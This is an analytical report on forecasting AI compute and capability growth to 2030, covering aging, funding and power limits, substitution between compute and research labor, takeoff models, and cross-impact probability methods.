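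Weighting the scenarios by the middle of each range gives average growth of 2.2% a year, close to the 1.5% to 2% that most forecasters expected. The model therefore mainly adds a wider spread of outcomes, and a continuation of recent growth is the least likely of the three scenarios. In its outlook for 2026, Vanguard (2025) raised its estimate of the chance of 3% growth in the coming years to as much as 60% and put the odds that AI disappoints at 25% to 30%.

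The probabilities look more precise than the evidence allows. No one can estimate AI's effect from data that end in 2023, so Davis and colleagues assumed that AI would follow earlier general-purpose technologies, with an initial dip in productivity and a peak effect after seven or eight years. Their main precedents are electricity and computers, and two cases are weak evidence about the odds for a third. The model also keeps the strengths of its links constant over time. A rise in the deficit has the same effect in a young population as in an old one, so the model has feedback but no interaction in the strict sense.

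Models differ on whether faster technological progress raises or lowers interest rates. Davis and colleagues estimate that slower progress raised the US natural rate by 0.45 percentage points between 2019 and 2023, because firms that automated less needed more workers. Rachel finds that faster growth raises rates, as do Auclert and colleagues. A forecaster who includes AI's effect on the cost of capital therefore has to decide whether AI raises or lowers it before estimating by how much.

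Vanguard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells funds that hold the stocks and bonds whose returns it forecasts. Its 2026 outlook recommends particular kinds of both. The estimates may still be right, but they are not independent research, and nobody can check a forecast for 2028 to 2040 against results yet.

### What aging can change by 2030

Aging has a small effect on the 2030 compute forecast, even under assumptions that exaggerate it. In rich countries, the ratio of people over 55 to those aged 21 to 55 rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year between 2015 and 2025, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. At that rate, four more years would add 6 points. In their robot estimates, a 6-point rise corresponds to about one more robot per thousand workers, or 17% of the 2014 average for these countries. The table assumes that demand for compute responds to aging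 as strongly as robot adoption does, and that suppliers can meet that demand immediately.

The estimate for workers uses the 3.3% loss from the electrician example and assumes compute falls in proportion. The estimate for saving spreads the 1.2-point fall in rates evenly from 2024 to 2100, which gives 0.06 points in four years. The estimate for public debt assumes a rise of one point by 2030, far faster than the equation implies. The last column shows how long compute takes to grow by the same percentage at the baseline rate of 2.5 times a year.

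| Effect of aging | Change in 2030 compute | Equivalent growth time |
|---|---|---|
| More demand for automation | +17% | 2 months |
| Fewer skilled workers | −3% | 2 weeks |
| More household saving | +0.2% | Less than a day |
| More public debt | −3% | 2 weeks |

Together the four effects raise the baseline of 2.3 billion H100-equivalents by about 10%. The baseline is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, so a forecaster can leave aging out. The time horizon would change even less, since aging affects it mainly through compute.

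A financial crisis is the main exception. Goodhart expects bond markets to fall sharply from time to time as long as public finances remain unsustainable. Within weeks, such a fall could make investors unwilling to fund data centers. The table leaves out this effect because it is based on fixed budgets. Aging would be only one of several causes of a crisis, and forecasters would do better to assign one a probability than to treat it as part of a trend.

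By 2040 the effects are larger. At the recent pace, the age ratio in rich countries will have risen by another 21 points, close to the gap between Germany and the United States that accounted for half of their difference in robot adoption. By 2075, one in three American adults will be over 65, according to Straub's slides for *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*. Growth in compute will probably also have slowed by 2040, so a given percentage of compute will equal more months of growth. If compute grew 20% a year, the 17% in the first row would equal ten months of growth instead of two. Forecasts of how widely countries use AI in 2040, or of how much AI adds to their output, should therefore include aging, even though a compute forecast for 2030 need not.

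## Combining the trends in equations

A forecaster can turn these links into a model that runs one year at a time. Each year begins with stocks of chips, power and researchers. The model calculates what they produce together and uses the result to set the next year's spending. A minimal version has four lines:

chips owned = last year's chips + spending × compute per dollar

running compute = the smaller of chips owned and power × compute per watt

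research output = a production rule that combines running compute with research labor

next year's spending = a rule that depends on revenue, and so on how capable AI has become

The second line treats chips and power as strict complements. Research needs a more flexible rule, because good researchers can make up for some missing compute by choosing their experiments carefully. The last line closes the feedback loop. To show the uncertainty, the forecaster runs the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation).

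### How far labor can replace compute

Economists usually use a production rule with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is research labor (human or AI) and a is the weight of compute. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually state it as the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use 2^s times as much compute per worker, or 1.4 times at s = 0.5 and 4 times at s = 2. The inputs are complements when s is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

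Suppose both inputs have equal weight and research labor grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. At s = 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times its old level. At s = 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times its old level. At s = 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit as r approaches zero is √(K × L), or 3.2 times the old level.

| Elasticity s | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 1,000 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
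|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

At s = 0.5, increasing labor alone can at most double output, because the labor term shrinks toward zero and leaves 1/0.5. More compute raises that limit. Doubling compute alone raises output 1.3 times, while combining it with the tenfold rise in labor raises output 3.3 times, a larger gain than the sum of the two separate gains. The second row uses an exponent of −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with this exponent, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

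The choice of s matters most when labor grows enormously, as it could with AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so the third column is the relevant one, with values from 2 to 266.

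Today's smaller gains are weak evidence about s. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* considers researchers who produce eight times as much code with AI and estimates how much faster their research goes overall. The estimate is about 2.8 times, whatever the elasticity between coding and other work. If the two are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by more than eight times to produce that much code. But each unit of that speedup is also worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel.

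### Why the estimates conflict

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated s from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the laboratories used far more of it per employee. This implies an s of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

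They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the share of spending that went to wages fell. Companies behave this way when they cannot replace one input with the other. This second version gives an s of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and labor look like perfect complements.

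The data are too weak to support either one over the other. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Whitfill and colleagues later assumed that training took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If the ratio of research to training compute changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

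The dispute is over whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and AI might learn to do it better. But some methods work only at large scale. History is evidence against very low values of s. With s = 0.5 and equal weights today, the formula implies that when laboratories had a hundredth of today's compute, ten times as many researchers would have raised output by only 1%, which is hard to believe.

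Whitfill and Wu show why it matters whether s is above or below 1. They consider a case where AI can do everything human researchers do and the number of chips stays fixed. If s is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when λ, the response of algorithmic progress to research effort, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If s is below 1, progress does so only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused the same acceleration.

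At s = 1, compute slows the loop without capping it, and the size of the slowdown depends on labor's weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that λ/β is about 0.95 at OpenAI and that compute has about two-thirds of the weight. With compute fixed, λ/β is multiplied by labor's one-third, which gives 0.32, well below the 1 needed for acceleration. The slowdown study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cites the same work but gives labor two-thirds, which still leaves the result below 1. The later study probably swapped the weights, because the growth rates behind the estimate reproduce 0.95 only when compute has the larger one.

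### When AI speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did largely on its own, with only broad human oversight, grew from 1% to 26%.

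*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate whether such a loop sustains itself. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops are added together. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even if compute and staff stay fixed.

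Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI finds new improvements 1.2% faster. This loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Suppose existing algorithms also help researchers find new ones directly, with an elasticity of 0.3. The total is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows. If either link in the first loop were a quarter stronger, the total would be 1.05 and progress would speed up. Because the links in a loop multiply, a small change in one can determine whether progress speeds up or slows, and a single weak link can limit the effect of the others.

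Cunningham and colleagues calibrate this condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They find that progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration a very loose first draft and says the evidence cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The acceleration could also stay narrow if AI improved much more at AI research than at other work.

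*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways in which AI progress feeds back into research. AI can learn to do more research tasks (capability), or it can need less compute for the tasks it already does (efficiency). Neither can replace the other. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the work left to people limits the pace of research. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

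Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate capability. Long tasks make up a shrinking share of research work, and with METR's mix of task lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. Each doubling of research effort then raises the limit that human work places on research by about 3.5 doublings, but produces only about 1.07 doublings of efficiency. Both numbers must be above 1 for progress to accelerate by itself, and the efficiency figure is barely above it.

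Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs only span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and learning the true elasticity between research tasks only 2%. That doesn't contradict Whitfill and Wu, because the model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments.

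### Three models of the whole chain

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model uses three CES functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, labor and effective compute. Their output determines how much capital, compute and automation there will be in the next time step, while labor and general productivity follow paths fixed in advance.

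In Davidson's simulations, the median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2045, 3.6 years after AI that can do a fifth of it. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment part of the model. One module turns spending on chips, factories and research into effective compute. Another calculates the share of work that AI can automate from effective compute, and a third turns automation into economic output, part of which pays for more compute. Building capacity faster costs more, and limits on energy can slow growth. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give artificial general intelligence in 2034.

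GATE calculates the investment that an imaginary planner who knows the future would choose as best for society. It therefore does not predict how much bond buyers will lend. Users can add uncertainty about whether AI will succeed, which tends to reduce investment. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and represents algorithmic progress as a single number, although some improvements help mainly at large scale.

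The AI Futures Model of December 2025 predicts when AI will replace all the human coders at one leading AI company, how soon afterwards AI will match the company's best researcher, and how fast progress will then be. It combines coding labor and experiment compute using a CES rule with a median s of about 0.87. The model also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Once coding labor is abundant, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck, and better taste gets more out of each experiment.

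Changing a model's structure can shift its forecasts by years. With Eli Lifland's settings, the December model predicted superhuman coders about five years later than the group's AI 2027 model had. The group attributes about one year of the change to including experiment compute and another to slower growth in compute and staff. About two more years came from predicting a smaller boost from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Other settings account for the remaining year.

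The dates moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had raised their estimates of how fast METR's time horizons were growing, and Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought AI needed for this from three years to one year.

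In its update for the second quarter, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coders. Kokotajlo estimates that coders work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that human coders become unnecessary when the speedup reaches 20 times. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed of a coder without AI, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives the first half of 2028. But a METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low. Starting from a speedup of 1.04 would take 44 months, almost two years longer.

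The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods and acknowledge they may have favored values that confirmed their views. They also assume in their forecasts that AI advances as fast as technically feasible and that governments do not intervene to slow it.

| Trend | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
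|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Not an input | A limit on growth | Only through an assumed path for compute |
| Chip production | Yes, with hardware research | Yes, and faster expansion costs more | Only through the assumed path |
| Cost of capital | No | Partly | No |
| Population aging | No, labor follows a set path | No | No |
| AI capability | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the most detail |

GATE models the cost of capital only through the higher return people require on their savings when they expect faster growth, as in the interest-rate formula of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. It has no lenders who might lose confidence within a week, as investors did in November 2026, and its one representative household never retires. Vanguard's model includes aging, deficits and interest rates, but it represents AI as a boost to productivity and leaves out compute. For 2030, leaving out lenders matters much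 more than leaving out aging, which has very little effect by then, because the amount of outside money could change the 2030 total threefold.

### Time horizons when compute slows

The slowdown study by Whitfill and colleagues uses only one link, from compute to time horizon, and compares the result with plain extrapolation. They estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings as a nonprofit, and converted it into arithmetic operations. They used OpenAI's projections through 2030 and held growth at its 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that the compute a dollar buys would continue to improve at its past rate. These inputs produce the delays already described for month-long tasks, four years at 50% reliability and seven at 80%.

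That forecast assumes that only compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, so Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version in which human researchers contribute. In this version, if compute growth halved while hiring continued, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. It still leaves out AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than those of human staff.

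They also allowed for a pattern they had seen among the largest models, where each increase in compute lengthened the horizon by less. This raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. So if returns to compute are falling, the main forecast is closer to the shortest delay than to the longest.

### Inputs that move together

When a forecast multiplies two uncertain inputs, their logarithms add, and the variance of the logarithm of the result is

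σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two logarithms and ρ is the correlation between them. A simulation that draws the inputs independently sets ρ to zero. If the inputs tend to be high or low together, the last term is positive and the simulation gives too narrow a spread. If one tends to be high when the other is low, the term is negative and the spread is too wide.

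Suppose both standard deviations are 0.5. If the draws are independent, 80% of results fall within a factor of 2.5 of the median. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 3.0, and with −0.5 it is 1.9. Compute and algorithmic progress are probably positively correlated, because both grow with spending. Power capacity and compute per watt may be negatively correlated, because owners who can't get more power replace old chips sooner.

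The correlations between inputs in the AI Futures Model change its results considerably. Every doubling of AI's contribution to research is at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where superhuman coders arrive in 2027. Some inputs speed up progress both before and after superhuman coders arrive, and the model's developers also linked the growth of coding ability to the growth of research taste. A forecaster who sampled the two periods independently would miss much of the risk that a fast start leads to a fast finish. Kokotajlo doubts that a fast start makes a fast finish more likely, because if superhuman coders arrived later, AI would have more compute to use.

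Tadepalli drew the inputs independently because they came from unrelated data sources, but quantities from unrelated sources can still affect each other. Tadepalli's efficiency figure is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff, and laboratories that hire faster probably also improve efficiency faster. When the top and bottom of a fraction rise together, the fraction changes less, so Tadepalli's interval of 0.45 to 2.52 is probably too wide. The simulations do capture one connection, since the growth of staff appears in both conditions for acceleration, but it has little effect. One condition holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%, so both would hold in 48% if they were independent, compared with the 49% that Tadepalli found.

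### The 2030 baseline with limits on power and funding

The baseline of 2.3 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 assumes that nothing limits growth. The next table adds two ceilings from the end of 2026. The funding ceiling limits spending growth to 40% a year, which needs about $1.2 trillion of outside money in 2030. The power ceiling limits growth in AI power capacity to 47% a year while chips become 40% more efficient.

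| End of year | Baseline (millions of H100-equivalents) | Chips that funding allows | Chips that power can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 2027 | 146 | 127 | 117 |
| 2028 | 367 | 266 | 241 |
| 2029 | 922 | 542 | 495 |
| 2030 | 2,309 | 1,088 | 1,019 |

Running compute follows the last column, so it reaches about 1 billion, 44% of the baseline. The earlier power table gave 790 million because it also applied the 47% growth to 2026. The higher figure is right only if every chip bought this year is running, which would mean power capacity nearly doubled in 2026. If many chips don't have electricity yet, 790 million is closer.

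Feedback would lower the total further. In 2027 there is enough power to run only about 92% of the chips that companies could afford. Suppose disappointing revenue from the idle chips cuts the amount of new power built each following year by 8%, and the cuts accumulate. Capacity in 2030 would then be about 236 gigawatts instead of 267, and running compute would be 900 million. The 8% is an illustration, since nobody has measured how strongly investors respond to idle chips.

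The two ceilings are so close that either could be the lower one. To allow for this, suppose both have a median of 1.05 billion and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, so that each is within a factor of about 2.2 of its median in 80% of draws. That is roughly the spread between the slow and fast growth rates for power considered earlier. In every draw, the lower ceiling sets the total.

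| Correlation between the ceilings | Median total (millions) | 80% range (millions) | Chance of reaching the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 760 | 390–1,400 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 830 | 410–1,700 | 3% |
| 1 | 1,050 | 490–2,300 | 10% |

The correlation changes the median by less than half, but it changes the chance of reaching the baseline tenfold. A middle correlation is the most reasonable because many of the same companies pay for chips and power, while grid queues and turbine orders delay only power. That gives a forecast of about 0.8 billion, with an 80% range of 0.4 to 1.7 billion. The range depends on growth rates chosen by judgment, so it is less certain than the three rows make it look. If spending overcame the power delays, the forecast could easily be too low.

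A slowdown in compute would also shorten the time horizon. Growth from 57 million to 830 million in four years is a factor of 1.95 a year, which on a logarithmic scale is 72% as fast as the baseline. If the horizon's doubling time of six and a half months corresponds to the baseline's growth in compute, the slowdown formula gives a 50% horizon of about 1,750 hours at the end of 2030, just under a working year, instead of 7,200. Agents would reach 7,200 hours about a year and a half late. If the doubling time instead corresponds to the 3.3-fold growth in compute since 2022, the horizon would be only about 760 hours, or four to five working months. Both figures assume that laboratories keep the same share of the world's compute for research.

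AI could cancel the slowdown by speeding up research. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and colleagues attribute about 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms. If AI doubled that contribution, horizon growth would rise from 72% of its trend to about 105%, and the 7,200-hour baseline would still hold. In the CES example, ignoring duplicated work among researchers, doubling research output without more compute takes 3.3 times as much labor at s = 2 and four times as much at s = 1. At s = 0.5, no amount of labor would quite double output.

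## Estimating how events change each other's probabilities

Yearly equations suit quantities that change gradually, such as power capacity or chip output. But events that either happen or don't could also hold back compute before 2030. Investors could stop funding data centers within a few weeks, or a war could halt chip exports from Taiwan. Cross-impact methods use experts' judgments about how such events affect one another to estimate probabilities for the whole set.

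### From a card game to a computer program

In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed a game, *Future*, for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes how it worked. Each card showed a possible future event and its probability, which the designers had mostly set by judgment. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event occurred. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events. After they had done this for every card, the events that had occurred made up one scenario. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes the best investment was in a different event that would help bring about the one they wanted.

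Gordon writes that an event occurred if the die showed a number equal to or greater than the event's probability. Under that rule, more likely events would occur less often, so he probably meant the reverse, which is the rule he gives for the computer version.

In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, wrote a program at the University of California, Los Angeles, that played the game many times and counted how often each event occurred. In that program, an event that failed to occur did not change the probabilities of the others, and the formula for adjusting probabilities could raise a 20% chance to 36% at most. The 1994 version corrects both weaknesses.

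### Gordon's procedure

The 1994 procedure has five steps, which an invented example for 2030 can illustrate. The example has three events. In a funding cut (C), investors sharply reduce funding for AI data centers. In a power shortage (E), a lack of electricity leaves many AI chips idle. In a compute slowdown (S), running compute ends 2030 below 0.7 billion H100-equivalents.

1. List the events. Analysts search the literature, interview experts and merge events that overlap. Most studies use between 10 and 40. An event missing from the list cannot affect the result.
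2. Estimate the initial probability that each event will happen by a given year. In the example, C has a probability of 0.35, E of 0.30 and S of 0.40.
3. For each pair, ask what the probability of one event becomes if the other occurs, and then ask the same question in the other direction. Suppose a funding cut raises the probability of a slowdown to 0.75.
4. Convert each answer into an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A slowdown starts with odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. After a funding cut the odds are 0.75/0.25, or 3, so the cut multiplies them by 4.5.
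5. Simulate. The program picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event occurs if the number is smaller than its probability. The program then multiplies the odds of the other events by the matching ratios and picks the next event, until it has decided them all. It repeats the whole process many times, and the share of runs in which an event occurs is its new probability.

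The forecast of 0.4 to 1.7 billion from the yearly equations also gives a slowdown about a 40% chance, but the other numbers are made up. Because the program multiplies odds, every probability stays between 0 and 1.

An event that fails to occur also carries information, so the program needs a second set of ratios for that case. Experts don't have to supply them, because the law of total probability does:

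P(S) = P(C) × P(S|C) + P(not C) × P(S|not C)

Here 0.40 = 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × P(S|not C), so the probability of a slowdown without a funding cut is 0.21.

To test a policy, the forecaster changes one probability and reruns the simulation. Gordon tries this with five events in the chemical industry. Experts put the chance of declining returns on conventional research at 20%, or 40% if governments intervened more in innovation. But when he makes intervention certain, the chance of declining returns in the simulation is only 29%.

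The random order is the likely reason. In about half of the runs, the program decides the research event before it reaches the intervention, which then comes too late to affect it. Averaging 20% and 40% gives 30%, and the same averaging reproduces all his other results for that test to within a percentage point. The simulation therefore shows only about half of the effect that the experts described, so a forecaster who wants to know what would follow a funding cut should decide the cut first in every run. *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016) proposes an alternative method that assigns each event to a time step and settles the earlier ones first.

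### What an initial probability already includes

An expert who gives a slowdown a 40% chance may be assuming that nothing else on the list happens, or may already have allowed for the chance of a funding cut and a power shortage. Gordon accepts both readings and says analysts frequently use the second.

The interpretation of the 40% changes the answer considerably, even when the model includes only the funding cut and the slowdown. If 40% is the chance of a slowdown when funding holds up, the overall chance is 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.40, or 52%. If 40% is the overall chance, the chance when funding holds up is 21%, as calculated above.

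Mixing the two readings counts the funding cut twice. Suppose an expert means 40% as the overall chance, but an analyst treats it as the chance in isolation and reports 52%. The extra 12 percentage points come from a risk the expert had already included. The 1968 program made this mistake easy because it left the 40% unchanged in every run without a funding cut.

Panula-Ontto recommends overall probabilities because they are easier to judge. To judge an event in isolation, an expert has to imagine the state of every other event at once. That is impossible when a factor has several outcomes, one of which must occur, such as low, medium or high growth in chip production.

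If the experts supplied overall probabilities, the simulation should return roughly the same numbers. Gordon attributes any differences to inconsistent judgments and to the combined effects of three or more events. The simulation is then useful mainly for checking the experts' judgments and estimating how the other probabilities would change if one event became certain.

### Limits on each pair

Overall probabilities restrict the answers that experts can give about pairs. In Gordon's example, event A has a probability of 0.50 and event B of 0.60. Out of 100 possible futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. They can happen together in 50 at most. Among the 60 futures with B, A therefore happens in between 10 and 50, and P(A|B) must lie between 0.17 and 0.83. In general:

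(P(A) − 1 + P(B)) / P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

Gordon's separate equation for the lower limit has a misprinted sign, which turns it into a second upper limit. A program that used this equation would reject every answer above 0.17 in this example. The sign is correct in his combined formula, his worked example and Panula-Ontto's version.

If an answer falls outside the limits, either it or one of the initial probabilities is wrong, and only the experts can say which. Gordon considers what they learn from resolving such conflicts one of the main benefits of the method. But the limits often rule out nothing. The probability of a slowdown given a funding cut, for example, can be anything from 0 to 1, because a slowdown is the more likely of the two events and their initial probabilities add up to less than 1.

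### Causes and conditional probabilities

Gordon's first example matrix passes this test and is still impossible. Event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 of 0.40. He gives P(1|2) as 0.60 and P(2|1) as 0.50. Bayes' rule requires that

P(1|2) × P(2) = P(2|1) × P(1)

because both sides equal the probability that the two events happen together. The left side is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24, and the right side is 0.50 × 0.25, or 0.125. On the first figure, event 1 almost never happens without event 2. On the second, it happens without event 2 half the time. All twelve judgments in the matrix lie within their limits, yet all six pairs break Bayes' rule.

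The judgments in Gordon's chemical example show how this happens. Wider use of plastics raises the chance of government intervention from 20% to 30%, because people will demand protection from pollution. Government intervention lowers the chance of wider use of plastics from 15% to 10%. Both are sensible claims about causes, but they cannot both be conditional probabilities. If intervention is more likely given wider use of plastics, wider use must also be more likely given intervention.

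A conditional probability describes what an expert should believe after learning that an event has happened. Turoff and Banuls (2011) describe cross-impact questions this way, since the analyst changes an expert's view by having them suppose they know for certain how one event turns out. A causal impact describes what would follow if someone made the event happen. Experts often answer the causal question, and the program treats their answer as a conditional probability.

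Dating the events can remove some of these conflicts. A power shortage leads developers to order more gas turbines, and more turbines make a shortage less likely. If the list treats a shortage in 2027, orders in 2028 and a shortage in 2030 as separate events, the first raises the probability of the second, and the second lowers the probability of the third.

Because of problems like these, Jackson and Lawton concluded in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (1976) that forecasters should not use the method, as it then stood, for quantitative work. They still recommended it for prompting discussion and thought some of its results could serve as a rough guide.

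### Three judgments that cannot all be true

Checking pairs is not enough even when they all satisfy Bayes' rule. In the 2030 example, suppose the experts settle on three conditional probabilities:

P(S|C) = 0.75, P(S|E) = 0.65, P(E|C) = 0.15

The last is half of the initial 0.30, because a funding cut means fewer new chips and so reduces demand for power. All three lie within their limits, and the reverse probabilities can be calculated with Bayes' rule. But no joint distribution (a set of probabilities for all eight combinations of the three events) fits them.

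A slowdown and a funding cut happen together with a probability of 0.35 × 0.75, or 0.2625. A slowdown and a power shortage happen together with a probability of 0.30 × 0.65, or 0.195. These add up to 0.4575, but a slowdown has a probability of only 0.40, so all three events must happen together with a probability of at least 0.0575. This is impossible, because all three can't be more likely than a funding cut and a power shortage together, which have a probability of only 0.35 × 0.15, or 0.0525.

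Gordon's simulation does not reveal this. With these judgments and the reverse ones calculated with Bayes' rule, it gives final probabilities of 40% for a slowdown, 34% for a funding cut and 29% for a power shortage. Those are almost exactly the initial values, so a forecaster would probably conclude that the judgments were sound.

The contradiction disappears if P(S|E) is 0.63 or lower. If it is 0.55, the probability that all three events happen together is between 0.0275 and 0.0525, and the probability of a slowdown given both a funding cut and a power shortage is between 0.52 and 1. Judgments about pairs of events can't narrow that range further, so the result depends on the rule the analyst chooses for combining them.

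| Rule for combining the two effects | Probability of a slowdown after both events |
|---|---|
| Multiply the odds ratios, as Gordon does | 0.85 |
| Add the two shifts in probability | 0.90 |
| Choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which assumes least beyond the judgments | 0.97 |
| Multiply the two ratios of probabilities | 1.03 |

Only the last rule gives an impossible answer, and nothing the experts said favors any one of the other three. The analyst can choose between them by asking the experts how likely a slowdown is if neither of the other events happens. An answer of 3% implies a 75% chance of a slowdown after both events, and 5% implies 91%. An answer of 10% would mean that the experts' estimates are still inconsistent.

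Someone who only needs the overall chance of a slowdown can ignore this gap, because that chance is 40% in every case. The gap matters more to a data center owner who could survive a funding cut or a power shortage but not both.

### Catching contradictions during the interview

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, ask experts a different question: how many times more likely does one outcome become if they learn that another has occurred? The answer is a multiplier:

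multiplier = P(A|B) / P(A) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The multiplier is the same in both directions. If a funding cut makes a slowdown 1.875 times as likely (0.75/0.40), a slowdown also makes a funding cut 1.875 times as likely, raising its probability from 0.35 to 0.66. Using one multiplier per pair of events halves the number of questions and ensures that the estimates for each pair satisfy Bayes' rule.

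A multiplier also doesn't show whether one event causes the other. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give the example of a building with a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. Neither sets off the other, but if one rings, the other is more likely to ring because there may be a fire.

To prevent contradictions among three or more events, Salo and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest answers consistent with the earlier ones before asking each new question. In the 2030 example, once the experts had given every probability except P(S|E), the program would show that P(S|E) must lie between 0 and 0.63. An expert who wanted to answer 0.65 would have to reconsider immediately, while the reasons for the earlier answers were still fresh.

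Experts can also answer with a range instead of a single number. The program then finds the lowest and highest risk among all the joint distributions that fit their answers. Salo and colleagues tried this on a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using nine factors such as earthquakes and how fast the barriers degrade. Each factor has two or three outcomes, which makes 1,152 scenarios. The table shows the highest possible probability that the radiation dose would exceed a safety threshold.

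| Information included | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| Ranges for each factor alone | 0.576 |
| Ranges for the links between factors | 0.571 |
| Six of the factors almost independent of one another | 0.427 |

Estimating the links barely reduced the highest possible risk, and most of the improvement came from ruling links out. In the last step, the multipliers between the six factors, which form many pairs, could differ from 1 by no more than half a percent. The numbers only illustrate the method and are not a safety assessment. This suggests that experts forecasting AI should spend time deciding which trends barely affect one another, as well as measuring the strongest links. But if they wrongly rule out a link, the range will be too narrow.

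### Fitting judgments that conflict

Analysts often collect all the experts' probability estimates first and find contradictions among them later. In the 1970s, the French futurist Michel Godet developed SMIC, a method that adjusts the estimates as little as possible to make them obey the laws of probability. Several adjusted sets can fit equally well, and Panula-Ontto reports that Godet admitted the choice among them is partly arbitrary.

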